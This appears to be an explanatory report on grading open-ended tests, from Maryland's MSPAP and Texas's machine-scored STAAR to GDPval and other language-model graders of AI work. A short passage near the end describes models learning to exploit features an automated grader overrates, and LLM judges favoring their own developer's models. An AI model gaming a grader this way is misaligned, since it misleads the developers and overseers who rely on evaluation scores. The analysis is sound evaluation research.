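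The state said that individual scores were not interpretable, but it sent them to schools, and some schools passed them on to parents. Hambleton and colleagues wanted this to stop unless the state redesigned the test.

### The demands of the federal law

Federal law had required individual scores since 1994. In September 2000, the U.S. Department of Education (2000) told Maryland that MSPAP probably could not produce them "without serious disruption" and offered to consider a waiver, which it later granted.

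The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, was stricter. It required states to test reading and mathematics every year in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school by 2005–06, and to test science once each in elementary, middle and high school by 2007–08. This raised the number of required tests from 6 to 17, according to GAO's *Title I* (2003). The law generally gave the department no power to extend the deadlines.

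The law allowed written answers. The Congressional Research Service's *State Assessments Required by the No Child Left Behind Act* notes that the law even called for measures of "higher-order thinking skills". But it also required a report on each student, and federal regulations required results before the next school year began.

| | Federal requirement | Maryland, MSPAP | Connecticut, before and after the law |
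|---|---|---|---|
| Grades tested in reading and mathematics | 3 to 8, and one in high school | 3, 5 and 8 | 4, 6, 8 and 10; then 3 to 8 and 10 |
| Scores | Every student | Schools | Every student |
| Results | Before the next school year | Test in May, results in November | After a move from fall to spring, test in March, results in August |
| Questions | Any type | Performance tasks only | Multiple choice and written answers |

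Maryland could not get comparable individual scores from three booklets with different content and difficulty. Hambleton and colleagues had described three alternatives. The state could give all students the same tasks, write closely matched booklets, or copy Massachusetts, where every student answered a common set of questions plus others assigned by matrix sampling. Each option required more questions per student, because an individual score based on a few tasks is unreliable. The test already took nine hours, so the reviewers suggested adding multiple-choice and other short questions.

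Annual testing would have doubled the number of elementary and middle grades tested, from three to six. Testing them all in the old way would have required roughly twice as many booklets and twice as many teachers to grade them each summer. The state could have saved some work by dropping social studies, which the law did not cover, but it would still have needed new tasks for grades 4, 6 and 7.

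The deadline was just as hard to meet. MSPAP results took about six months, and Hambleton and colleagues thought the state could save only a week or two without risking errors. Even if Maryland had moved the test from May to March, the same wait would have pushed the results to September. With more graders, the state would still have needed time to train them, ship the booklets and calculate the scores.

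Other states were also competing for testing companies' staff. The Congressional Research Service reports that from 1995 to 2003 universities awarded fewer than a dozen doctorates a year in psychometrics, the statistics of testing, and about 35 in related fields. In a survey of 23 states, about a third had significant scoring errors and a fifth got their results late. These problems affected multiple-choice tests too, but states with hand-scored tests had less time to spare.

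### Who paid for the new tests

GAO estimated what the required tests would cost all the states from 2002 to 2008, depending on the type of question.

| Questions | Development | Administration, scoring and reporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice only | $668 million | $1,233 million | $1.9 billion |
| Each state's existing mix | $706 million | $3,237 million | $3.9 billion |
| Multiple choice and some written answers in every state | $724 million | $4,590 million | $5.3 billion |

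GAO estimated that including written answers would add about $3.4 billion to the cost of testing, with 98 percent of the increase going to giving, scoring and reporting the tests. North Carolina spent about $0.60 to score a multiple-choice test, while Massachusetts spent about $7 to score one with many written answers. Even GAO's most expensive option included some multiple-choice questions, so a test with none, like MSPAP, would presumably have cost more.

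State spending on testing rose sharply, from almost $423 million in early 2001 to almost $1.1 billion in 2007–08, according to Vu's *Do State Tests Make the Grade?* The earlier figure comes from a survey by the news site Stateline and the later one from a research firm, so they may not count exactly the same things. Hoff (2001), in *States Spend Nearly Half-a-Billion On Testing*, gives the Stateline total as $400 million and notes that states account for testing costs in different ways. The increase itself is clear, though, because 48 of 49 states told GAO in a later survey that their spending on the required tests had grown.

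Federal testing grants were $387 million in 2002 and $407.6 million in 2007. Without adjusting for inflation, the 2007 grants equaled about 60 percent of the increase in spending since 2001.

Each state's grant was $3 million a year plus an amount based on its school-age population, regardless of the type of test, so a state that chose written answers had to pay the extra cost itself. GAO estimated that Connecticut would get about $41 million over the whole period, and that a multiple-choice program would cost it $28 million and its existing mix of question types $68 million. The grants would therefore cover every required test if the state used multiple choice, leaving $13 million for other permitted uses, but the state would have to pay $27 million itself to keep its written answers.

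Testing was still a tiny share of education spending, but testing offices had to work within their own budgets, and some legislatures were hostile to hand scoring. In 2009 Minnesota's legislature, short of money, banned spending state funds on hand scoring, and the state used federal money instead.

### The end of MSPAP

MSPAP was already in trouble when the law passed. Its scores had climbed until 1998 and then leveled off. *Controversy Surrounds Release Of Maryland Test Results* (Keller, 2002) reports that the number of schools whose average fell by 10 percentage points or more tripled in the 2001 results. The state delayed the results for two months while experts checked them.

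The experts found nothing wrong, and the statewide share of satisfactory scores had fallen by only about 1 point, to 44 percent. But Montgomery County, the largest district, publicly doubted the results. Its share had dropped by about 4 points, and scores fell at 15 of its 20 schools with a national award for excellence. Officials replied that the margin of error could be up to 14 points for a small school. This doesn't explain why large drops became three times as common, since the margin had presumably been about as wide in earlier years, though it might explain a bad year at one school. Wei and colleagues report that other local leaders then joined in and urged the state superintendent, Nancy Grasmick, to halt the test.

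When Grasmick released the MSPAP scores in January 2002, she announced that the state would overhaul the test to produce individual results. By April the state planned to replace it. *Md. to Phase Out Innovative Testing Program* (Hoff, 2002) reports that the state gave MSPAP to third- and fifth-graders one last time that spring and let most middle schools skip it. The new test would start in 2003 and reach every grade from 3 to 8 by 2006. Grasmick promised to include as many performance tasks as time and money allowed. By 2009, Maryland's test was mostly multiple choice, according to Education Week.

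Federal law was only one reason Maryland ended its test. Local officials had long complained that the test took nine hours and gave them too little information about each child. Christopher Cross, a former president of the state board, told Hoff that public pressure would probably have forced the change anyway and that the law sped it up. Maureen DiMarco, who had advised Governor Wilson during the fight over California's test, said she was surprised only by how long Maryland's had lasted.

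### How Connecticut adapted

Connecticut introduced its tests more slowly. The Connecticut Mastery Test began in 1985 in grades 4, 6 and 8, and the Connecticut Academic Performance Test for tenth-graders followed in 1994. Both combined multiple-choice questions with written answers and gave each student a score. The results carried few consequences at first, so the state could revise the tests without disputes over rewards or penalties.

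The federal law required Connecticut to expand its tests but not to invent a new kind. The state moved the Mastery Test from fall to spring, extended it to every grade from 3 to 8 in 2006, and added science in 2008. A contractor scored the answers between March and August.

The tenth-grade test still had a good deal of writing in it around 2010. According to *Through a Looking Glass* (Pecheone, Kahl and colleagues, 2010), written answers made up 25 percent of the questions on the mathematics test and 33 percent of those on the test of reading for information. Essays made up 70 percent of the questions on the writing test, and the test on responding to literature had no multiple-choice questions.

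In 2007 Connecticut dropped its tenth-grade laboratory task, in which students did an experiment during the test, but kept written questions about five experiments that students did in ordinary science classes. Wei and colleagues attribute the loss of performance tasks to the cost of testing more grades. This is plausible, but the source they cite dates from 2000, before the law. For federal purposes, Connecticut also lowered its target for students from "Goal" to "Proficient", the next level down.

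In 2005 Connecticut sued the federal government, arguing that the law required more testing than the federal grants paid for. It lost, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2010. The two sides could disagree because, by GAO's estimates, the grants would have covered 147 percent of the cost of a multiple-choice program but only 59 percent of the cost of Connecticut's existing one. The state still kept questions that required written answers, and replaced its English and mathematics tests only when it joined a consortium of states in the 2010s.

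### Why one program lasted longer

Wei and colleagues attribute Connecticut's success to steady leadership, teachers' involvement, low early stakes and a mix of question types. Maryland also had the first two. Grasmick ran the state's schools from 1991 to 2011 and strongly supported MSPAP, and Maryland's teachers helped write the tasks and graded all of them. Leadership and teachers' involvement may have helped both programs last, but they can't explain why MSPAP ended first.

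The two states differed in question types, stakes, speed of introduction, and whether they reported individual scores. Lorraine McDonnell told the National Research Council that states had more room to adapt when they added new features gradually and kept their existing systems. Connecticut fits that description, but Maryland, with its 11 months of preparation, does not. Because these differences occurred together, comparing two states can't show which mattered most.

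The question types and individual scores are the most convincing explanation because they relate directly to the law's requirements. Multiple-choice questions cheaply gave Connecticut enough information about each student and left fewer answers to grade before August. Low stakes may have prevented disputes like the one in Montgomery County, but they would not have given Maryland individual scores. Ferrara concluded that a test can influence teaching without consisting only of open-ended questions.

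National figures also suggest that the law discouraged tests without comparable individual scores, such as MSPAP and Vermont's portfolios, much more than it discouraged written answers in general. Of 47 states that answered GAO's question, only 10 reported using more multiple-choice questions in reading, and 11 in mathematics. According to Vu, 15 states used only multiple choice in these subjects in 2005, and 12 did in early 2008.

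## Open-ended school exams that lasted, and machine scoring

Some exams that rely on human graders have grown. Advanced Placement (AP), a program of college-level courses and exams for high school students, had 15,404 graders in 2016 and 32,337 in 2025, according to College Board's *AP Reading Reader Participation 2016-2025* (2025). Texas also expanded its use of written answers in 2023 but soon gave most of the grading to a computer.

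### Advanced Placement

Most AP exams have a multiple-choice section, which a machine scores, and a free-response section. High school teachers and college faculty grade the free-response answers every June, some in person in four cities and the rest online. They first calibrate by practicing with the scoring guidelines until they apply them the same way. In 2025 they graded more than 20 million answers, according to the College Board, which runs the program. That is over 600 per grader. In statistics alone, 1,435 graders scored the work of 267,690 students, or about 187 students each, according to Barnet's *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses*.

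These numbers show that hand grading is possible on a very large scale, but they don't measure how often the graders agree. AP has two advantages that Maryland's test lacked. Its multiple-choice questions help produce a score for every student, as they did in Connecticut's mixed format. The College Board also charges a fee for each exam, so every additional student brings in money for grading.

Graders also seem to value the work. The College Board reports that nearly all say grading has improved their teaching. But 99 percent had taken part more than once, and teachers who disliked the work presumably did not return.

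The format changed in 2025, when students took about 3.8 million exams entirely on a computer. On another 2 million, they answered the multiple-choice questions on screen and wrote the other answers by hand. Typed answers would be easier for a machine to score, but the College Board still used human graders that year.

### Two federally funded consortia

In 2010 the federal government tried to bring performance tasks back into state tests. Arne Duncan, the education secretary, awarded $330 million to two groups of states, the Smarter Balanced Assessment Consortium and the Partnership for Assessment of Readiness for College and Careers (PARCC). At the time, 44 states belonged to at least one group. Each group was to write tests based on the Common Core, a set of shared standards for English and mathematics.

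Like New Standards in the 1990s, the consortia hoped to save money by sharing costs. Gewertz (2010), in *Study Finds Key Cost Savings for Performance Assessments*, reports that three testing consultants estimated the cost of a typical state test at $19.93 per student, and of one with more essays and performance tasks at $55.67. The consultants thought the second test could cost only $10 per student if 30 or more states joined together, used teachers as graders and adopted other savings. However, New Standards had found that sharing costs did not reduce the amount of grading, and using teachers could just move the expense to the schools, as in Vermont.

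Smarter Balanced originally planned two performance tasks per subject and cut this to one before the tests began. Even so, the first tests from the consortia were much longer than the ones they replaced, and sometimes more expensive, according to the Center for Assessment's *Reflections on Large-Scale State Assessment in the Twenty-Tens*. When schools first gave the new tests in 2015, as many as 20 percent of students in some states refused to take them.

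Much of the opposition was to the Common Core, federal influence, the collection of student data and the use of scores to judge teachers, and had little to do with open-ended questions. States also disagreed about testing time, scoring procedures and the design of score reports. PARCC dissolved, and by the end of the decade only about 16 states still gave a consortium test, usually Smarter Balanced.

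The Center for Assessment considers the consortia's tests a substantial improvement on earlier ones, and says that nearly every state that left adopted a test with similar goals. The consortia therefore influenced state testing more than their membership suggests. But they never produced the comparisons between states that Duncan wanted, and their experience gives little reason to think that sharing costs makes performance tasks secure.

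### Why Texas turned to machine scoring

A Texas law required the state's school test, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), to use fewer multiple-choice questions. The version introduced in 2023 had six to seven times as many questions with written answers as the previous one. The state wanted to keep these questions, but its director of student assessment told The Texas Tribune (2024) that they "take an incredible amount of time to score".

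Texas first used an automated scoring engine in December 2023, mostly for students retaking a test, and extended it to the main tests in April 2024. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading tests, explains how it works. The contractor Cambium Assessment trains separate models for each question on answers that people have already scored. The engine uses features of the writing, such as spelling, sentence variety and paragraphing, along with features related to meaning, to predict the score a person would give. After testing ended that spring, Cambium retrained the engine on a sample of the new answers and rescored all the answers.

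The state says the scoring engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it doesn't learn from one answer to the next. Walter Stroup, an education researcher, told The Austin Chronicle that it is still machine learning, since it learns from scored examples and then grades new work. Stroup is right about the method, but the state's point matters because students who write the same answer on the same day should get the same score.

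In spring 2024 the engine scored nearly 9.7 million answers on the reading tests. People then graded 28.2 percent of them, and the human scores replaced the engine's.

| Reason for sending an answer to a person | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Random check | 9.6% |
| Engine's confidence was low | 16.4% |
| Unusual wording or scores | 2.3% |

The engine also gave some answers a zero without sending them to a person. These included blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", essays of eight words or fewer, and essays copied mostly from the test. They made up about 10 percent of all essays, and nearly 16 percent of those in third grade.

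State officials have given conflicting figures for the savings. In 2024 they told The Texas Tribune that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary graders in 2023 and would now need fewer than 2,000, saving $15 million to $20 million a year. In 2026 The Austin Chronicle, citing the same agency, reported that the state had cut almost 10,000 of about 15,000 graders, for a net saving of about $9.8 million. Both accounts imply a cut of roughly two-thirds, so the proportion of graders cut is more certain than the saving.

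An exam can therefore keep its open-ended questions after a machine takes over most of the grading. Texas students still write essays, but most of the people who grade them now train and audit a scoring engine, much as people check the language models that grade AI output. They choose the sample answers that define each score, provide the scores the engine learns from, and read random or difficult answers. People still grade all the written answers on the Spanish-language tests.

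### How well the engine agrees with people

The technical report compares the engine with human graders on the random sample. This is the fairest sample, because the answers that were difficult for the engine are unusual by definition. The table averages the report's results for each type of answer. On essays, the engine uses two models, one trained to predict the first grader's score and the other to predict the second's.

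| Type of answer | Scale | Two people gave the same score | Engine and a person gave the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten sentence | 0–1 | 94% | 96% |
| Short answer about a passage | 0–2 | 76% | 79% |
| Essay, ideas | 0–3 | 64% | 66% and 69% |
| Essay, grammar and spelling | 0–2 | 69% | 67% and 72% |

The engine agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, and usually a little more. This is plausible because two people each make their own errors, while the engine learns how graders score on average. However, the comparison slightly favors the engine. For the short answers, an expert had settled some of the graders' disagreements before Cambium compared their scores with the engine's, and about a quarter of those answers were also in the engine's training data. The engine did just as well when Cambium tested it on separate answers, but two people had already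 agreed on the scores for most of these, so they were probably easier to grade.

The engine agreed less well with the total scores that students received for essays. The state adds two graders' scores together, so the scale for ideas runs from 0 to 6. The engine's predicted total matched the human total for 49 to 59 percent of essays, depending on the grade, and was off by two points or more for 7 to 13 percent. The report has no equivalent figures for a second pair of human graders, so it is unclear whether people would have done better.

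On average, the engine did not give noticeably lower scores than people did. On one third-grade question, it gave an average of 0.91 out of 2, and people gave 0.81. On third-grade grammar and spelling, it gave an average of 1.39 out of 4, and people gave 1.54. Most of the other differences were smaller.

This is good evidence that the engine reproduces human scores, but Cambium wrote much of the report about its own product, and agreement is only one part of validity. If graders undervalue an original argument, the engine will learn to undervalue it too. Some critics fear that the engine is worse than people at rewarding creativity. The state replies that the engine sends answers with unfamiliar wording to a person, but this might miss an original essay written in ordinary words.

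Students may also learn to write in ways that the scoring software rewards. A Brownsville official said in 2024 that the district was adding automated scoring tools to its test preparation. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, told The Austin Chronicle about trying AI feedback on a practice essay because "this is who's going to be your evaluator". This could inflate scores, as other kinds of test preparation did in Kentucky. The spring 2024 comparison cannot detect such inflation, because human graders might reward the same features.

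### Zeros, lawsuits and rescoring

The first complaints came after the December 2023 tests, when the superintendent of the Lewisville district reported a "drastic increase" in zeros on written answers. State officials said many of the students were retaking the test after a low score, but that doesn't explain the increase in Lewisville, where the students were taking it for the first time.

The state's other explanation is more convincing. Under the old rubric, students scored above zero if they wrote any answer, while the new one gave a zero to answers that were off topic or had no structure or evidence. A pilot on human-graded answers from spring 2023 also supports the state. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024) reports that the engine matched a human score at least as often as a second person did. The rubric was probably the main cause of the extra zeros,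 but it was hard for districts to tell because the state changed the rubric and the grading method within a year of each other.

STAAR scores help determine the letter grade that Texas gives each school and district, and repeated low grades can lead the state to replace an elected school board. Several districts sued to stop the release of the 2024 ratings, citing the new scoring. The Texas Tribune reports that an appeals court allowed the state to release them in July 2025.

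Districts also began to ask for human rescoring. The state charges them $50 per test but waives the fee if the score changes. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 2,758 requests for the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, or about one in five of those submitted. Corrections doubled from 2025 to 2026 while requests tripled, so the success rate fell.

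The corrections are weak evidence that the machine grades worse than people. People gave 42 percent of the scores that the state later corrected, although they graded only about a quarter of all answers. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the human graders, because the engine sends them the hardest answers. Districts also choose which tests to submit, and have no reason to submit one whose score looks too high.

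*STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026), a reprint of the Tribune's story, reports that the state changed the scores of less than 0.5 percent of all written answers on the reading tests. That is not the error rate, because nobody rechecked most of the answers. The table above suggests that if a second person graded every short answer about a passage, about a fifth of the scores would be different, whether a machine or a person had graded them first.

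Small changes can still matter to a school. In Dallas, 34 percent of more than 5,100 resubmitted tests got a higher score, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a summary of the Tribune's reporting. District officials estimated that rescoring helped five schools earn a better letter grade. At $50 for each unchanged score, the requests would have cost the district about $168,000. A district with less money or fewer staff may leave similar errors uncorrected.

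Some scoring problems in Texas don't involve the engine. In September 2026 the state gave about 27,200 students extra credit on the reading tests after an annual review. The credit was for typed answers of a word, number or phrase, none of which the engine had graded (Menchaca, 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*).

### Fewer written answers from 2027

Texas will replace STAAR in the 2027–28 school year with a new test, the Student Success Tool. Apart from one essay on the end-of-year reading test, it will use only questions that are "simple to score", according to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Assessment Updates*. Reading will therefore have one written answer instead of three, and science and social studies will no longer have any.

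The agency's stated reason is speed. The law that created the new test requires results within two business days after the testing period ends, according to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Students will write the essay in April, about a month before the rest of the test, to leave time for scoring. A computer could grade the other written answers almost immediately, but people would still need time to read the answers it sends to them.

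The Washington Examiner's *Texas legislature replaces STAAR Test with three new tests* reports that the state plans to keep combining machine and human scoring, with a larger role for people near the cutoffs. If an essay leaves a student one point below the next performance level, a person will automatically grade it again at no charge. The state introduced this rule in December 2025, two years before the law required it. The new rubric will reserve zeros for blank or nonsensical essays, which addresses one of the districts' first complaints.

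Machine scoring made it cheaper for Texas to keep written answers, saving an estimated $6 at most, or about that, per reading test, but it did not protect most of them from the demand for faster results.

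## GDPval's professional graders and their automated substitute

In September 2025, OpenAI announced GDPval, a test in which AI models do tasks from 44 occupations. People who work in those occupations compare the results with a professional's version. OpenAI also built an automated grader to predict the experts' verdicts. It agreed with the experts less often than they agreed with each other, whereas the scoring engine in Texas roughly matched the rate of agreement between people.

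*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). From each sector, it includes up to five occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer, such as lawyers, registered nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in total. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the results below are for this public set. Because of task-sampling error, five tasks are too few to show how well a model does in any one occupation.

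A typical GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours. The instructions are more complete than many real requests, and when OpenAI cut them to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5, its best model at the time, did worse. The tasks also leave out work that depends on talking to colleagues or using a company's own software.

### One task from brief to verdict

A later poster on *GDPval* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues reprints a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home, and the concierge has to write a PDF guide that shows the rest of the team how to book these stays. The model gets two Word documents, one with the booking steps and one with screenshots. The guide must include every step, look professional, and work both in print and on screen.

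A professional has already written a guide from the same brief. The grader, another experienced concierge, sees the brief, the two Word documents and both guides, without labels showing who made which. The grader decides whether the model's guide is better than, as good as, or worse than the professional's, and explains why in writing. The model scores 1 for a better guide, 0.5 for one as good and 0 for a worse one. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each result, so each model received nine verdicts per task.

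Suppose that two concierges prefer the professional's guide because the model left out a screenshot, while the third prefers the model's cleaner layout. The model's scores for this attempt are then 0, 0 and 1. Such disagreements are plausible because the brief asks for both a complete procedure and an attractive design. In the test's overall ranking, the order of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 also depended partly on how much the graders cared about appearance, because Claude did best on layout and formatting and GPT-5 did best on accuracy.

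The grading was not perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok, xAI's model, sometimes mentioned its own name.

Claude Opus 4.1 came first: graders rated 47.6 percent of its work as good as or better than the professional's. The top model on the poster has since scored about 74 percent.

### What the experts' time cost

An expert took an average of 109 minutes to judge a model's work on a given task for the first time, which cost $86 at median wages. Doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361, so judging the work took about a quarter as long as doing it.

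Nine verdicts on each of 220 tasks make 1,980 verdicts per model. At 109 minutes each, that is about 3,600 hours of work, which would cost about $170,000 at the median wage. The actual hours were probably lower, since graders presumably worked faster when they saw a task again, but people with 14 years' experience usually earn more than the median.

Checking time also limits how much a model can save an employer. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than professionals. But if an expert reviews each result and redoes any that is worse than a professional's, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as having the expert do everything.

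### How often the graders agreed

The automated grader is a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to compare two pieces of work as an expert would. Its average agreement with the experts was 65.7 percent, compared with 70.8 percent between the experts themselves.

These figures are not shares of identical verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the agreement between a human score H and an automated score A as

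agreement = 1 − |H − A|

Two identical verdicts count as 1, a win and a loss count as 0, and a tie paired with a win or a loss counts as 0.5. The same scoring applies to two experts, with H₁ and H₂ in place of H and A. In the invented concierge example, only one of the three pairs of graders agrees, so agreement is 33 percent. Without ties, an average agreement of 70.8 percent would mean that three experts all agreed about 56 percent of the time.

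As in Vermont, graders agree by chance more often when most verdicts are the same. If a model wins a share p of its comparisons and there are no ties, two graders who pick it at random at that rate will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The table applies this formula to five of the seven models OpenAI tested. The last column shows how often a grader who always chose the professional's work would agree with an expert.

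| Model | Share of comparisons won | Agreement by chance | Agreement from always choosing the professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% | 88% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% | 71% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% (including ties) | 50% | 52% |
| Average | 32.7% | 59% | 67% |

By this estimate, the experts agreed with each other about 12 percentage points more often than chance, and the automated grader agreed with them about 7 points more often than chance. The 5-point gap between 66% and 71% is therefore larger than it looks. These numbers are approximate because the calculation ignores most ties, leaves out two models and assumes the automated grader declared as many wins as the experts did.

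A rule that always chose the professional's work would have agreed with the experts about as often as the automated grader did. But every model would score zero under that rule, so it would be useless for comparing models.

Patwardhan and colleagues could have corrected for chance agreement with weighted kappa, which was designed for ordered scores. They write that standard statistics for this correction, such as Cohen's kappa, are less applicable because the verdicts have an order.

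The experts did not always agree with each other. OpenAI asked other professionals to re-rate GPT-5 work that had lost to a human professional's version. In about 23 percent of these second ratings, they preferred the model's work.

### Where the automated grader did worse

The automated grader agreed less with experts when it judged work from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that language models tend to rate their own answers higher. Such errors are especially bad for a company that wants to compare its new model with competitors' models.

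OpenAI also marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable and left them out of the agreement figures. The automated grader had no internet access, so it could not check tasks that involved finding music online. It could run only Python code, which ruled out three software tasks. It also had trouble with some fonts and with sounds other than speech. Better software could fix most of these problems, but until then the automated grader's scores cover a slightly different set of tasks from the professional graders' scores.

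OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) called the automated grader an experimental service that was less reliable than expert graders, and said the company did not use it to replace them.

### RAND's test of five grading methods

In April 2026, RAND, which evaluated Vermont's portfolios in the 1990s, published a study of how to make language models better graders. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had models score one piece of work at a time against a rubric, instead of choosing between two. They compared the models' scores with experts' scores on four datasets.

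The simplest method, called single rubric, gives the model the experts' rubric and the work in one prompt. In metaprompting, a language model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. The list-of-items method checks each required point separately and adds up the results. Criteria decomposition splits a general rubric into smaller, weighted criteria. The fifth method uses the program DSPy to try different prompts and keep the one with the lowest error on practice examples.

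The table shows how far GPT-4.1's scores were from the experts' on average, as a percentage of the scale. The rubric was broken up with list-of-items for the two biology datasets and with criteria decomposition for the others.

| Dataset | Work that experts had scored | Single rubric | Metaprompting | Rubric broken up | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 school essays | 13.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 20.2 |
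| HarmBench | 596 responses to harmful requests | 9.8 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 46.9 |
| BioTAQ | 48 answers about biology techniques | 12.0 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| TwistDNA | 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA | 3.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best every time. An error of 13.4 percent on the essays is about two-thirds of a point on their scale of 1 to 6. The more elaborate methods sometimes made grading substantially worse, but list-of-items helped some of the weaker graders. It cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, from 26.3 to 15.5 percent on the biology answers.

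Low error can be misleading for the same reason as high agreement. On TwistDNA, four of the five grading models had the same error, 18.8 percent, after DSPy changed their prompts. This would happen if they all gave nearly every attempt the same score. So a grader may be off by less than a fifth of the scale even if it cannot tell good attempts from bad ones.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded the essays, and three research assistants with little training in biology graded the BioTAQ answers. The model's error was about 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, though the biology difference could easily be due to chance. Dev and colleagues estimate that grading with the model took less than a thousandth as much time and money.

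This is good evidence for using a model in place of untrained graders, but it isn't good evidence for replacing experts. The groups were tiny, and the biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a small and fairly weak model. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. RAND tested only five grading models, four of them from OpenAI, and none that reason at length before answering. Newer models may well grade better, though the work they grade will be better too.

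Dev and colleagues make suitably limited recommendations. They suggest using language models to replace or assist nonexpert graders, and they urge developers to check a grader against experts in the subject before relying on it.

### What happens when a score becomes a target

Optimizing a grader's prompt with DSPy can make the grader worse. Experts' scores were scarce, so Dev and colleagues had one language model write practice answers and another check their scores. DSPy then searched for prompts that reproduced those scores. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1's error against real experts rose from 9.8 percent to 46.9 percent. Dev and colleagues think the prompts may have fitted peculiarities of the artificial examples.

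In this case, the program was adjusting the grader. A similar problem can arise when a developer adjusts the model that does the work, because any feature that the grader overrates becomes a way to score higher. Even mild selection has this effect. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task and an automated grader picks the best. Suppose also that the grader's errors are independent of the attempts' true quality, vary as much as it does, and follow a bell curve. On average, the winning attempt will score 1.46 standard deviations of true quality above the mean but be only 0.73 better, so half of the apparent improvement is grader error.

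In one GDPval experiment, OpenAI used this kind of selection, with GPT-5 choosing among four attempts, and also gave the model better instructions. OpenAI needed human graders to establish that the work had improved, and they preferred it 5 percentage points more often than before.

Training against an automated grader would apply much stronger pressure, since the model could learn which features earn high scores and produce them every time. A grader's agreement with experts before such training is weak evidence about its agreement afterward. This is a practical issue, because OpenAI reported in 2025 that additional training had already improved an internal version of GPT-5 on GDPval.

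### GDPval-AA and its three judges

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, runs its own version of the test, called GDPval-AA. It uses OpenAI's 220 public tasks but compares models with each other, and language models judge the results. The first version had a single judge, a Gemini model from Google.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, praised the company's openness but called GDPval-AA "not a good benchmark" and wanted people to stop reporting it, according to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Calls Out GDPval-AA Benchmark as Uninformative*.

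An unreliable automated judge can still rank models correctly over many comparisons. Suppose that experts prefer model A's work to model B's on 70 percent of tasks, and that the judge agrees with the experts 66 percent of the time, whichever model they prefer. The judge will then choose A on 0.70 × 0.66 + 0.30 × 0.34, or about 56 percent of tasks, so A still leads, but by less. This argument fails if the judge's errors favor one model.

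According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis switched to a rotating panel of three judges in June 2026 and set the scale so that the human experts' work had a rating of about 1000. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the later version 2.1. For each comparison, the company picks one judge from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and randomly labels the two submissions A and B. Gemini judges every task with audio or video files. The scale is now set by fixing the rating of another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600.

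In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by models from Meta and the Chinese company Kimi with 1857 and 1856. The margins of error were about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain even if the judges are right. The margins don't cover mistakes that all three judges share. Claude led DeepSeek by 266 points, which on the usual chess Elo scale means that the judges would choose Claude's work about 82 percent of the time.

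Random labels reduce the effect of presentation order, and a mixed panel limits the influence of a judge that favors its own developer's models. The rankings show no obvious sign of a large bias toward the judges' developers. OpenAI supplied one of the judges, but none of the top 15 entries was an OpenAI model. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows the correct ranking.

Artificial Analysis checked for this bias more directly in Harvey LAB-AA, a separate test of legal work, and found very little. That test also used human judgment to shape the scoring rules, which language models apply to each new model. Harvey, a company that makes legal AI, asked experts to choose between pairs of thorough answers and found that invented facts were a main reason for rejecting one. Artificial Analysis then changed its scoring so that a task scores zero if the answer contains a serious invented fact.

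### What companies reported in 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) still gave GDPval a prominent place. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of comparisons, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3 percent. OpenAI describes the test as covering 44 occupations but doesn't say who graded it, so it is unclear whether these scores came from experts. The announcement also cites Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests that then included GDPval-AA. Readers could therefore see two results that drew on the same tasks without learning how either related to experts' verdicts.

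The agreement figures from 2025 don't show whether an automated grader would be good enough for these newer models. If a model's win rate were 84.9 percent with no ties, two graders picking winners at random at that rate would agree about 74 percent of the time, which is more than the experts actually agreed in 2025. To find out, someone would have to measure agreement again on current models' work.

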